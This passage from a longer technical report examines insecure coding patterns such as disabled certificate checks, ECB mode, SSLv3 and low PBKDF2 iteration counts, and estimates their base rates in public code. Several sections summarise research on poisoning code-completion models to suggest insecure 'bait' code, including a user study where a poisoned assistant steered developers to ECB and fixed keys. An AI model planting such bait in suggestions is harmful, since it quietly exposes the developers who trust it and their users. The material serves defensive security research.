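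Five out of 14 interviews is good evidence that developers leave test settings in products, but it does not reliably show how often this happens, because the researchers only approached developers whose apps were already vulnerable, and most of those declined to talk. Explaining the problem to developers did not always lead to a fix. Three months after the warnings, 51 of the 78 developers had not fixed their apps, including five of the 14 interviewed.

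To measure how common broken checks were, the same team downloaded 1,009 popular free iPhone apps and attacked their connections. Of the 697 apps that used TLS, 98 (14%) were vulnerable and leaked sensitive information. All 98 had passed Apple's review before entering its store. Because the researchers carried out the attack, this figure counts vulnerabilities rather than weaknesses. It includes broken checks of every origin, so it doesn't show how many began as test settings.

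### Tying the exception to its context

Fahl and colleagues concluded that educating developers would not solve the problem and that the test setting should not be in the app. They built a version of Android with a switch in the phone's developer menu that turned off certificate checks for one chosen app on that phone. A developer who forgot to turn the checks back on would endanger only her own phone, because the app that users installed was unaffected.

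Google adopted a related design in Android 7, released in 2016. An app's network configuration file can include a `debug-overrides` section, which lists extra certificates to trust during debugging. Android applies this section only to builds marked as debuggable, and Google Play refuses such builds, so the exception can stay in the source code without affecting users. It is also narrower than `verify=False` because it adds trusted certificates but leaves verification on.

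Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, measured how developers used the new file. They collected 1,335,322 free apps and could analyse the network configuration of 96,400. Of these, 10,085 used `debug-overrides`. Another 41 had put the certificate of a debugging tool, such as Charles Proxy, in the part of the file that also applies to users. These tools sit between an app and its server so that developers can read the traffic. The true number may be higher than 41, because the researchers recognised the tools by the word "proxy" in the certificate's name. Even so, misplaced certificates seem to have been rare among developers who used the file.

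Many developers did not rely on the file, and Android still allowed them to write their own certificate checks in code. Oltrogge and colleagues ran a static analyser on 15,000 randomly chosen apps and found vulnerable checking code in 5,511 of them (37%). A 2012 study by Fahl's team had found such code in 1,074 of 13,500 Android apps (8%). The two studies used different tools, so the increase may not be real. The later tool also could not detect whether an app ever ran the code, or distinguish the developer's own code from library code. The share of apps that were actually vulnerable was therefore probably lower than 37%.

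Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its store would block apps with broken certificate checks. To test this, Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 harmless apps with different faults, and the store accepted 16. One of the two it blocked ignored certificate errors when displaying web pages. When the researchers put the same fault behind a debugging switch, the app passed. The other blocked app contained an old crash-reporting library with a faulty check that the app never used. Yet the store accepted an app that did use a check that approved every certificate. In these cases, the store's decision had little to do with whether the fault could hurt anyone.

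Python instead changed the default. Until 2014, its standard library did not check certificates on `https` connections, which surprised many users. In *PEP 476*, the proposal that changed this, Gaynor (2014) argued that such connections had been failing silently, because anyone who types `https` expects to reach the right server. Since versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3, Python has checked certificates by default. Programmers who need an exception can pass the result of `_create_unverified_context()` to a single call, although Gaynor preferred that they add the server's certificate to the trusted list. The proposal covered only web connections, because bad certificates were still far more common on mail servers.

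Python 2.7.9 began verifying certificates by default, so the same plain call to open an `https` address is unverified in 2.7.8 and verified in 2.7.9. Anyone reading an old file therefore needs to know which version of Python ran it. The new default protected programmers who had never thought about certificates. It also means that a programmer who wants an unverified connection in newer code usually has to disable verification explicitly, which a reader or an analyser can find in the source.

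Administrators of private networks with self-signed certificates found that the upgrade broke their programs, and they could not always edit the source. *PEP 493* (Coghlan, Kuska and Lemburg, 2015) gave them an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on. In Python 2.7.12 and later 2.7 versions, setting `PYTHONHTTPSVERIFY` to 0 turns off the default check without any change to the code. *PEP 493* kept the variable out of Python 3, partly because it gives an attacker who can change a program's environment another way to weaken the program. In one sense the setting belongs on the machine, since the machine's network is the reason for it, but it also means that a source file that looks safe may run without the check.

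### An exercise: judging from the file alone

Suppose a reader has only a source file that turns off certificate verification, without the folder name, project history or knowledge of where the program runs. The table lists what she might find in each case.

| Case | Clues in the file | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | The same function starts the server and connects to it | Very little |
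| Replacement check | A verification function next to the setting | Nothing, if the whole function is in the file and she reads it carefully |
| Mail delivery | The code tries encryption first and falls back to plain text | Whether the operator requires verified delivery |
| Scanner | A loop over many hosts that reads certificates and sends no password | Whether another file uses the results as if they were trustworthy |
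| Internal network | A private address such as `10.0.0.5` | Who else can reach that network |
| Temporary workaround | A comment such as "remove after renewal" | Whether the renewal has happened |
| Forgotten test setting | Often none | Whether the author still knows it is there |

The version of Go's example file that still sets `InsecureSkipVerify` in its local test also has an example that pairs the setting with a replacement check. A reader can tell the two uses apart and accept both because the code that makes each one safe is right beside the setting. In the local test, the client connects to a server that the same function has just started. The comment about the untrusted test certificate helps explain this but, like `usedforsecurity=False`, would not be enough to show that the use is safe.

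In a harder example from CodeQL's documentation, a short function, `doAuthReq`, receives a request from elsewhere in the program and sends it with certificate verification disabled. According to the documentation, this code is acceptable in a test but should not be used in production. The function's name suggests that the request carries login credentials, which an impostor server could steal, but a test might send made-up credentials to a local server. Knowing the request's address would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the address comes from another file.

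Many real uses of `verify=False` probably resemble `doAuthReq` more than Go's examples, because programmers tend to write network code as small functions that take an address as an argument. A reader of such a function has to look at its callers or its deployment, and may still be unable to tell a forgotten test setting from bait planted by an attacker, because neither the programmer who forgot it nor the attacker has any reason to leave an explanation.

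## ECB mode and other outdated cryptography

Analysers flag the encryption mode ECB as well as `verify=False`, which disables certificate checks. ECB's danger depends mainly on the data it encrypts, and the source file often shows what that data is. ECB can therefore be easier to judge than `verify=False`, whose danger depends mainly on who controls the network.

### What ECB leaks

A block cipher is an algorithm that uses a secret key to turn a fixed-length block of data into another block of the same length. AES, the usual choice today, works on 128-bit (16-byte) blocks. Under a given key, different input blocks always produce different output blocks, so anyone with the key can reverse the operation.

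Most messages are longer than 16 bytes, so a program needs a rule for using the cipher repeatedly. Such a rule is called a mode of operation, and ECB (Electronic Codebook) is the simplest. The program cuts the message into blocks `P_1`, `P_2` and so on, and encrypts each one separately under the key `K`:

`C_i = E_K(P_i)`

ECB mode computes each ciphertext block from only the key and the corresponding plaintext block, so under the same key, two ciphertext blocks are equal exactly when their plaintext blocks are equal. Anyone who sees the ciphertext can therefore find repeated plaintext blocks without knowing the key.

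Suppose a company encrypts a salary file in which each entry is 16 characters long. The table shows three entries, with invented ciphertexts cut to their first few digits.

| Employee | Plaintext block | ECB | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | `salary=000052000` | `9c41…` | `3d58…` |
| Ben | `salary=000087000` | `e07b…` | `a2f6…` |
| Chloe | `salary=000052000` | `9c41…` | `71ce…` |

Chloe can open the encrypted file but doesn't have the key. In the ECB version, her entry matches Ana's, so she learns that Ana also earns 52,000. The entries match because each one starts at the beginning of a block. If Ana's entry started one character later, its text would fall across two blocks and no longer match Chloe's. Database records often line up with blocks. So do areas of a single colour in an uncompressed picture, which is why its outline can remain visible after ECB encryption.

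Chloe may also be able to change her pay by copying Ben's block over her own, if she can write to the file and nothing else checks its integrity. In *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a review for NIST, Mouha and Dworkin (2023) point out that an attacker can substitute ECB blocks without affecting how the neighbouring blocks decrypt.

CBC (Cipher Block Chaining) removes the repeats by mixing each block with the ciphertext before it:

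`C_i = E_K(P_i ⊕ C_(i−1))`

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which compares two blocks bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies an initialisation vector (IV), an extra block that an attacker must not be able to predict. The program now XORs Ana's and Chloe's salaries with different blocks before encrypting them, so the encrypted results differ.

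CBC still doesn't reliably reveal tampering. An authenticated mode such as GCM also computes a tag, a short check value, and decryption fails if the tag is wrong. TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated modes. Schuster and colleagues used CBC as the secure counterpart to ECB in their poisoning experiments, although it fixes only the leak and not the tampering problem.

A careless replacement can be worse than ECB. In CTR (Counter) mode, the program encrypts a counter and XORs the result with the message. If it starts the counter at zero for every message under the same key, it XORs each message with the same sequence of blocks. XORing two ciphertexts then cancels that sequence and leaves the XOR of the two messages, so an attacker who knows one message can work out the other. ECB would have shown the attacker only which blocks were equal. A search for ECB would flag the original program but miss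 the flaw in its replacement.

### Where ECB is sound

ECB's leak is harmless if no blocks repeat or if revealing the repeats doesn't matter. Mouha and Dworkin cite the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway's observation that ECB keeps uniformly random data confidential. For example, a random 128-bit key fits into one AES block, so a program can encrypt it under a second key with a single ECB call, and an observer would learn nothing useful. Mouha and Dworkin still prefer a mode designed for encrypting keys, because it also detects changes and handles longer keys.

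ECB is also a building block for other modes. Running a block cipher on a single block is the same as using ECB on a one-block message. A programmer who writes CTR mode by hand in Python may create the cipher with `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` and feed it successive counter values. The line looks like a mistake, but the counter isn't secret and never repeats if the programmer has written the mode correctly.

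Mouha and Dworkin give another example from the identity cards of US government employees. To check that a card is genuine, a reader sends it a challenge, and the card encrypts the challenge in ECB mode with its secret key. The encryption proves that the card has the key and isn't meant to hide anything. An impostor can see the challenge but can't compute the answer without the key. The reader must never reuse a challenge, or the impostor could replay an answer recorded earlier.

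Tests of encryption software use ECB for a similar reason. A programmer takes a key, a plaintext block and the correct ciphertext from a published list, then checks that her code produces the same ciphertext. All three values are public. NIST's validation programme for AES relies on automated ECB tests partly because it has no automated test for CTR mode.

QUIC, the protocol that carries much of today's web traffic, uses ECB in every connection that encrypts with AES. Its packets have numbers, which could help an observer to follow a user from one network to another. The 2021 standard RFC 9001 hides them in three steps:

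1. The sender encrypts the contents of the packet with an authenticated mode.
2. It takes 16 bytes of the resulting ciphertext and encrypts them again in ECB mode under a separate key.
3. It XORs the first five bytes of the output with the packet number and a few other bits of the header.

The input in the second step is ciphertext that anyone on the network can already see. It looks random, so repeats are extremely unlikely. The receiver takes the same 16 bytes from the packet, repeats the calculation and recovers the number. Replacing ECB with a mode that adds a random IV would break the protocol here, because the receiver would get a different result.

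In the last four examples, the input to ECB isn't secret, and each call handles a single block. A reader who finds `MODE_ECB` can look for these two signs. A function that takes exactly 16 bytes and returns a mask for a packet header is probably fine, but one named `encrypt_customer_record` that pads text of any length probably isn't.

### Old devices, old files and NIST's position

Some programs use ECB because the system at the other end supports nothing else. Suppose a warehouse's door readers accept only commands encrypted with Triple-DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, in ECB mode. The software that controls the doors has to use ECB, but the setting is still unsafe because anyone who records the traffic can see when the software repeats a command. The warehouse's owner has accepted this risk to avoid the cost of new readers.

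If a company encrypted its archive in ECB mode ten years ago, anyone with a copy can already see the repeats, and decrypting the archive reveals nothing more to them. Saving new records in the same format, however, creates a new leak. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft of NIST's guidance for US federal agencies, likewise disallows ECB for encrypting secret data but permits decryption as "legacy use". By default, a program should then treat the decrypted data as no better protected than data that was never encrypted. The draft applies the same rule to Triple-DES in any mode, so it disallows encrypting the door commands as they are now, both because they use ECB and because they use Triple-DES.

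This distinction helps someone who has only the source file, because a program that calls the decryption function but never the encryption function is probably reading old data.

NIST's formal position is more lenient than the draft. Its standard for these modes, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques* (Dworkin, 2001), defines ECB as one of five confidentiality modes. It adds that ECB "should not be used" where visible repeats are undesirable, which leaves the judgement to the programmer. A separate NIST guide used to say that ECB was not recommended for general use, but according to Mouha and Dworkin, the next revision dropped that statement.

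In 2022, NIST proposed in its *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* to approve ECB only where another of its standards specifically allows it, as with the identity cards. NIST adopted that plan in April 2023 but reported in February 2025 that work on the revision had not yet begun. In the meantime, Mouha and Dworkin (2024) published the final version of their review, and Barker and Roginsky released their draft a month later.

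The tighter rules still seem to be a proposal. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes* (2017), a list of approved modes last updated in November 2025, includes ECB without restriction. In April 2026, the page for Barker and Roginsky's draft showed no later version. NIST's *News & Updates* from late June to 22 October 2026 mentions neither a final version of the draft nor a revised standard for the modes. So a programmer who says that NIST approves ECB is still technically right, though the agency has made clear that it doesn't want anyone to encrypt secrets with it.

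### Adobe and Zoom

The largest known failure of ECB happened at Adobe. In October 2013, attackers stole a database of more than 150 million user records, which soon appeared online. Adobe had encrypted the passwords with Triple-DES in ECB mode, using the same key for all of them. Nobody has published the key, but outsiders could still work out many of the passwords.

They did so the same way Chloe learned Ana's salary. Users with the same password had the same ciphertext, so the most common ciphertext almost certainly stood for one of the most common passwords. Adobe had also stored users' password hints unencrypted. If a thousand people shared a ciphertext and one of them had written "one to six" as a hint, that hint revealed the password of all thousand. Jeremi Gosney, a password-cracking specialist, concluded that about 1.9 million accounts used `123456`. Longer passwords also leaked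 in part, because Triple-DES has 8-byte blocks and two passwords with the same first eight characters had the same first ciphertext block.

Besides using ECB, Adobe made the mistake of encrypting passwords instead of storing a salted hash of each one, as companies normally do. A salted hash is the output of a one-way function applied to the password and a random value that differs for every user. ECB made the stolen passwords readable without the key. CBC with a fresh IV for each password would have hidden the repeats, but anyone who obtained the key could still have decrypted the whole database.

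In April 2020, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that Zoom encrypted audio and video with AES in ECB mode. All participants in a meeting shared one 128-bit key, although Zoom's documentation had promised 256-bit encryption. NIST calls the use of ECB for confidential information a severe vulnerability and cites Zoom as its example. Zoom switched to GCM with 256-bit keys within about two months.

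However, the Citizen Lab did not show that an eavesdropper without the key could reconstruct a meeting. Zoom compressed its video before encrypting it, and compression removes most repetition, so identical 16-byte blocks were probably much rarer than identical passwords at Adobe. The researchers also worried about the keys, which came from Zoom's servers, sometimes in China. Anyone with the key could decrypt the meeting, whatever the encryption mode. ECB was a poor choice for Zoom and easy to avoid, but the evidence that it exposed anyone's conversation is weak.

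### Why programmers keep choosing ECB

Mouha and Dworkin write that ECB is popular because it is the easiest mode to implement, as it needs no IV. With CBC, a programmer has to generate an unpredictable IV for each message, store it with the ciphertext and supply it again for decryption. If she forgets to supply it, the beginning of the message decrypts to nonsense. With ECB, she needs only the key and a message of the right length, so the code often works at the first attempt. An ordinary test that encrypts a message and checks that it decrypts correctly will pass in either mode.

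Programmers can also use ECB without knowing it. In Java, `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` doesn't specify a mode, so the standard library defaults to ECB. A search for the letters "ECB" would miss that line.

Even specialists get this wrong. Mouha and Dworkin's examples of software with a vulnerability due to ECB include Jenkins, a widely used tool for building and testing programs, and Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library.

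*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested what happens when a coding assistant recommends ECB. The researchers first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students with some paid programming experience. Only 44 (18.5%) found the faulty line in a piece of code with flawed AES encryption. Most of those who distrusted coding assistants complained of wrong or unsuitable code, and just three cited security.

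Oh et al. then invited 30 professional developers, with ten years of experience on average, to complete three programming tasks, one of which was to encrypt users' social security numbers with AES in Python. Ten had a code generation tool, which writes a whole passage from a description in English; ten had a code completion tool, which continues what the programmer is typing; and ten had no assistant but could search the web. Without telling the developers, the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it suggested ECB and a fixed key written into the source code.

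| Assistant | Used ECB | Used a fixed key |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned code generation | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned code completion | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| None | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

(One developer without an assistant did not finish the task.)

The generation tool clearly affected the use of ECB. All eight developers in that group who used ECB had taken it from the tool's suggestion. Most of the group asked the tool for code first, skimmed the result and checked whether it ran. The gap between three out of ten and one out of nine could easily be due to chance. Developers with the completion tool tended to start with a web search, and when they pasted a complete example from a website, there was no code left for the tool to complete.

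Participant C8 started with CBC, which was the right choice, but switched to ECB because he was trying to get his program to run. The program had failed because he had left a method incomplete, which had nothing to do with the mode. While he was fixing the error, the completion tool suggested ECB and he accepted it. When he then got a key-length error, he also accepted the tool's fixed key, and later explained that he hadn't felt like working out the length himself.

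C8 was one of 12 participants who worked mainly in cybersecurity. Seven of those 12 used ECB, compared with five of the other 17 who finished the task. The groups are too small to show that security specialists do worse, but nothing in the results suggests that their background helped them avoid ECB.

The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of having an assistant. This matters because ordinary models sometimes suggest ECB too. Four of the nine developers who worked without an assistant used a fixed key, which shows that developers also make serious mistakes without any help.

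In this task, a nine-digit social security number fits into one block, and ECB always encrypts the same number to the same ciphertext. An attacker who can create accounts and read the encrypted database could register with guessed numbers until one of the ciphertexts matched the victim's. If she already knew the last four digits, she would need at most 100,000 guesses. The fixed key is a worse flaw than ECB, since anyone who sees the source code can decrypt every number at once.

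### Code that became insecure with age

ECB has had the same flaw since its invention, but other patterns were good practice when programmers adopted them and became weaknesses later, even though the code did not change.

SSLv3, the last version of SSL, dates from 1996. In 2014, Google researchers published an attack called POODLE that lets someone who controls the network steal login cookies from an SSLv3 connection. The internet's standards body banned the protocol a year later. Code can still have legitimate reasons to request SSLv3, such as checking whether a company's servers refuse it.

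Python's names for the protocol versions make mistakes likely. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` selects the broken version, while the safe `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` is another name for `PROTOCOL_TLS` and selects the newest version that both sides support. Schuster and colleagues used `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` as a bait because a programmer used to seeing the safe constant may not notice the missing digit. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` may also look familiar because some of Python's own functions used it by default until version 3.6, released in 2016. But many current installations no longer include SSLv3, so the bait would cause an error there instead of an insecure connection.

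Before Python 3.6, even a connection made with the safe constant, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, could fall back to SSLv3 unless the programmer or the underlying library prevented it. Later versions exclude SSLv3 by default, so upgrading Python made old code safer, as it did with certificate checks.

A line that requests one particular TLS version can become insecure without being changed. `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` selects TLS 1.0, once the best version available in Python. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced that its revised TLS guidelines will not generally allow TLS 1.0 or 1.1, and will change the wording on server support for TLS 1.2 from "should" to "may". A file that requests TLS 1.2 by name is fine today, but an analyser may well flag it in a few years.

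Password-based encryption becomes outdated more gradually. People choose passwords that are too short and predictable to serve as encryption keys, so a program first runs the password through a hash function many times. This repetition slows down an attacker who has stolen an encrypted file and guesses passwords. If the program uses an iteration count of *c* for each password and the attacker's hardware can perform *h* iterations per second, she can test *h/c* passwords per second.

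Suppose an attacker can perform 10 billion iterations per second and has a list of a billion likely passwords. She gets through the list in 100 seconds if the iteration count is 1,000, and in almost 17 hours if it is 600,000. The legitimate user waits a fraction of a second in both cases.

As hardware gets faster, *h* rises, so the program has to raise *c* too. A standard from 2000, RFC 2898, recommended at least 1,000 iterations. By 2023, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers, recommended 600,000 for a common variant of the method. Django used 10,000 by default in 2012 and a million in 2025. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues chose low iteration counts as another bait and still gave "at least 1000" as the recommendation. An analyser with that threshold would pass some programs that most security engineers would now reject.

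A low iteration count can also be harmless. If the "password" is a long random string from a key generator, no list of likely passwords contains it, so a single iteration is enough. Test suites often use a low count on purpose because creating thousands of invented users would otherwise take too long. A program that opens an old encrypted file must use the count the file was encrypted with, or it will compute the wrong key.

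To judge an iteration count of 1,000, a reader needs to know what it protects and when the programmer wrote the line. That count followed published advice in 2001, but in a new product it is either a mistake or deliberately planted. Git records the date of every change, but a corpus that keeps only the latest snapshot of each repository can lose that date, so a line from 2001 looks the same as one an attacker added last week.

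## How common insecure code is in public repositories

A reader who doesn't know who wrote an insecure line, or when, can still judge it by how often honest programmers write the same thing. For example, `verify=False` alone is weak evidence of an attack if one in ten files that fetch a web page contains it, but the file deserves a closer look if only one in ten thousand does.

### Base rate and conditional base rate

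The base rate of an insecure pattern is the share of files in a corpus that contain it when there has been no attack. The conditional base rate is the same share among only the files that use the relevant function.

The two can differ enormously. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, published counts that give both for `verify=False`. One part of their sample of Python code contained 432,243 files. Of these, 4,124 called `requests.get`, and 471 of those set `verify=False`. The base rate is therefore 471 out of 432,243, or 0.11%, while the conditional base rate is 471 out of 4,124, or 11.4%. If *u* is the share of files that use the function and *c* is the conditional base rate, then

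base rate = *u* × *c*.

Here *u* is just under 1%. The base rate is low because few Python files call `requests.get`, not because programmers who call it are careful.

A defender can use the base rate to estimate how many files a rule would flag in a whole corpus, which is about 1,100 in every million files like these. The conditional base rate matters more to someone judging a single file that calls `requests.get`. It is also closer to what a model learns, since training pushes the model towards the frequencies found in similar contexts. In the hypothetical corpus of 100 files used to explain precision and recall, 20% of clean files contained the setting. The real figure in this sample is roughly 10%.

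Many surveys count repositories instead, and usually classify a repository as insecure if any of its files is insecure. If each file contains the pattern with probability *b*, independently of the others, a repository of *m* files contains it with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)^*m*. With *b* at 0.11%, that is about 10% for a repository of 100 files and 67% for one of 1,000. The true shares are likely to be lower because files aren't independent: a programmer who disables the check in one place will probably do it elsewhere. But these surveys will still count large projects as insecure more often than small ones, even if their programmers are equally careful.

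### Counts from poisoning experiments

Researchers who poison code models often count how many clean files already contain the insecure code they use as bait. These counts are the most direct evidence on base rates because each one covers a specific piece of code in a known set of files. Yan and colleagues made such counts in two separate parts of their sample.

| Pattern | Part | Files that call the function | Files with the pattern | Share |
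|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify=False` in `requests.get` | 1 | 4,019 | 427 | 10.6% |
| `verify=False` in `requests.get` | 2 | 4,124 | 471 | 11.4% |
| `0.0.0.0` in a socket's `.bind()` | 1 | 423 | 22 | 5.2% |
| `0.0.0.0` in a socket's `.bind()` | 2 | 404 | 24 | 5.9% |

The two parts have nearly the same rates, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Both parts come from the same collection, so this doesn't show that other corpora have the same rates.

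Both patterns are probably more common than the table shows. Programmers can also disable certificate verification in `requests.post` or for a whole session, which a search for `requests.get` misses. For servers, the researchers counted only the literal address `0.0.0.0`. An empty string has the same effect, but they classed it as safe to keep their definition of a successful attack simple.

Their remaining bait is much rarer. In Flask, a Python framework for web applications, the `render_template` function builds a page and neutralises any code a visitor has typed into a form. The bait calls Flask's template engine, Jinja2, directly, which skips this protection by default. In the second part of the sample, 536 files used `render_template` and 10 contained the bait. If no file did both, the conditional base rate is 1.8%. The base rate is one file in about 43,000.

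Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, counted three baits in 614,901 Python files from 18,310 public repositories. They found seven instances of the same direct call to Jinja2 and 87 unsafe calls to `yaml.load`, which reads a configuration file and, in this form, may run code that an attacker has hidden in it. They also found 504 calls to `send_file`, a Flask function that sends a file to the visitor's browser. A visitor who can choose the file name may be able to fetch a file from outside the intended folder. The safer function, `send_from_directory`, blocks such requests.

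Conditional base rates can only be estimated from these numbers, because Aghakhani and colleagues counted the safe alternatives in only 40% of the repositories. They found 1,345 files with `render_template`, 862 with `yaml.safe_load` and 88 with `send_from_directory` in that 40%. Dividing each count by 0.4 gives a rough total for the whole sample, which puts the insecure option at about 0.2% of cases for Jinja2, 4% for `yaml.load` and 70% for `send_file`. The true shares of files may be lower, because the insecure count includes every repeated call within a file.

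Although 70% of these programmers chose `send_file`, the insecure way to send a file, the function is harmless when the program picks the file itself, for example to send every visitor the same price list. Many of the 504 calls may be of this kind, and the search could not separate them from the dangerous ones.

Both teams counted direct calls to Jinja2, so their samples can be compared. The base rates are similar, at 2.3 files per 100,000 in one and 1.1 calls per 100,000 files in the other. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The conditional base rates differ about ninefold (1.8% and 0.2%), mainly because Aghakhani and colleagues' sample has far more Flask code, with `render_template` in roughly 0.5% of files against 0.12%. A defender who uses a conditional base rate from another corpus could therefore be badly wrong about their own.

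Code that chooses an encryption mode is uncommon. Schuster and colleagues trained their models on 2,800 of the most-starred Python repositories, and only 2% of these, about 56, contained code that selects a mode for AES. The probabilities from their unpoisoned model give a crude estimate of how often those programmers chose ECB. In each of two test projects, the model assigned ECB a probability of 3.8% and CBC more than 90%. Programmers therefore probably chose ECB in only a small minority of cases in the training files, although the surrounding code also affects a model's probabilities.

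Researchers can't estimate how much code is insecure overall by counting one pattern. Both test projects used CBC, so a search for `MODE_ECB` would have missed them, but a reviewer of the paper noticed that both misused encryption. One had a fixed initialisation vector in its source code. The other decrypted messages without first checking whether anyone had altered them, which might let an attacker recover parts of the text.

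### Surveys of cryptographic misuse

Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2021), in *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild*, downloaded the 895 most-starred Python repositories on GitHub and their dependencies. Their static analyser, LICMA, looked for ECB mode, predictable initialisation vectors in CBC mode, fixed keys, fixed salts, and fewer than 1,000 iterations in password-based encryption. They excluded test code.

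They reported that 52% of the projects that use cryptography have at least one misuse. The same data also support much lower figures.

| What to count | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse, among projects that use cryptography | 81 of 155 | 52% |
| Possible misuse, among all projects | 81 of 895 | 9% |
| Possible misuse in the project's own code, among projects that use cryptography | 12 of 155 | 8% |
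| Definite use of ECB, among projects that use cryptography | 5 of 155 | 3% |

Only 7% of the 1,501 misuses that LICMA reported were in a project's own code. The rest were in packages that the projects depended on. Many projects shared the same packages, so only 290 of the misuses in dependencies were distinct. For example, 34 projects had a misuse that came from Scapy, a package for building and inspecting network traffic. A deduplicated training corpus would keep roughly one copy of Scapy, so the 52% figure is a poor guide to what share of the corpus's files contain a misuse.

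LICMA classified only 85 of the 1,501 misuses as definite, meaning that it could trace the relevant value and confirm that it was insecure. If a function received its key as an argument and LICMA could not find the caller, it reported a potential misuse, even though the caller might supply a secure key. Of the 85 definite misuses, 32 used a single iteration for password-based encryption, 18 used a fixed salt, 14 used a fixed key (all in Scapy), 13 used ECB and 8 used a fixed initialisation vector.

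In a 2013 study, Egele and others found at least one misuse in 87.9% of the Android apps that used cryptography. Wickert and colleagues, who cite this study for comparison, suggest that Python programmers do better because their libraries are better designed. For example, the Python package `cryptography` steers programmers towards a ready-made tool that chooses the encryption mode for them, whereas Java's standard library can select ECB by default. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also examined different kinds of programs with different analysers, eight years apart.

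A third study they cite found misuses in 24% of firmware images written in C (firmware is the software built into a device). This figure is lower than the other two, but it is a share of all the images analysed, including any that used no cryptography.

*GitHub Considered Harmful?* (2022) found at least one misuse in 59.7% of the sequences of calls to a cryptographic library that it took from GitHub. It also compared them with correct versions, and they scored 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of textual similarity, so insecure cryptographic code can evidently look very much like secure code.

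### Why surveys disagree

Surveys of Android apps report different rates of broken certificate checks, even though they look for nearly the same fault. Fahl's team found faulty checking code in 8% of apps in 2012. *An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities* (2014) reported insecure checks in 10 of 26 open-source apps (38%). *Danger is My Middle Name* (2015) reported that, of 93 apps that used TLS, 46 (49%) contained a component that accepts every certificate and 48 contained one that accepts every host name. Oltrogge and colleagues found faulty checking code in 37% of apps in 2020.

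One reason is that some surveys count faulty code whether or not the app ever runs it. Others tend to omit that distinction when they cite the result. *TrustBase* (2016), a paper on repairing certificate checks, describes the 8% of apps from the 2012 survey as "vulnerable", although that figure came from a search for suspicious code.

The rate also depends on which apps are sampled, because large apps usually include many outside libraries, each of which may bring in a faulty check. The 26 open-source apps in the 2014 study came from F-Droid, a catalogue of free software, and the researchers read the source code by hand. The 38% found in such a small sample could be far from the true rate.

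Researchers also define the fault differently. Some broken certificate checks are easy to recognise because programmers gave them names like `TrustEveryoneTrustManager`. Others check some of what they should. *Okara* (2026) used AI models to extract 7,375 snippets of code responsible for broken checks from 3,944 apps. Many accepted any certificate, but some checked only that the certificate had not expired, and others only looked for particular text in it. A survey that searches for code that accepts any certificate would miss these partial checks.

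Popularity could raise or lower the rates. Popular repositories have more people reviewing them, but they also tend to be larger, which raises the chance of at least one alert. Wickert et al. and Schuster et al. both studied projects with many stars. Most repositories in a corpus the size of The Stack v3 have few or no stars, and their rates could be quite different.

Finally, surveys differ in whether they include test files. Wickert and colleagues left them out, which makes sense for a study of security. But training corpora often include test files, so a survey that excludes them may understate how often an insecure pattern appears in training data.

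Yan and colleagues did not count how many of the 471 files with `verify=False` were tests. That count would help a model's developer estimate how much of the problem would disappear if she removed test folders. Wickert and colleagues offer only limited evidence on this question. They also looked at 51 projects written in MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, and found two that called its built-in encryption module only from tests.

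### What AI models write when researchers test them

AI models now write a good deal of the code in public repositories, which could raise or lower these rates. If AI writes a share *a* of the files, and a pattern appears in a share *h* of human-written files and *g* of AI-written ones, its overall rate is

(1 − *a*)*h* + *ag*.

Suppose people use `verify=False` in 11% of the relevant files, AI uses it twice as often, and AI writes 30% of these files. The overall rate then rises to 14.3%. A large change would require AI to write most of the code or to differ from people by much more than a factor of two.

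The most alarming figures for AI-written code come from test prompts. For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode, which sells security scanning, gave 11 models 80 short programming tasks in the summer of 2026 and checked the answers with its own scanner. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. On average, the models produced a secure solution 56% of the time, almost the same rate as in the company's first report.

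Results varied widely around the average, depending on the weakness. Across the models in Veracode's data, 87% of the code was secure when the task was choosing a cryptographic algorithm, and 83% was secure for database queries. The share was only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's log. Veracode explains that a model can learn to avoid a broken algorithm as a general rule. Preventing log injection requires information about whether a piece of text came from a stranger, and the function the model is completing often doesn't show that.

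Veracode's failure rate can't be assumed to hold for AI-written code in general, because the company deliberately chose tasks with a tempting insecure solution, and most programming tasks don't have one. It also tested the models without security instructions, and without the tools and human review that a programmer might use. Its results therefore don't support its claim that, because AI writes about half the code at companies that have adopted it, the same failure rate now applies to half of their code. Veracode also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although this doesn't make its measurements wrong.

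Researchers who don't sell scanners have found similar problems. *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 17 Python tasks adapted from an older security test. CodeQL flagged 10% to 37% of the valid answers, depending on the model. But these tasks were also designed to invite a particular weakness, so the result can't be used as a base rate for public code.

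### What AI models add to public repositories

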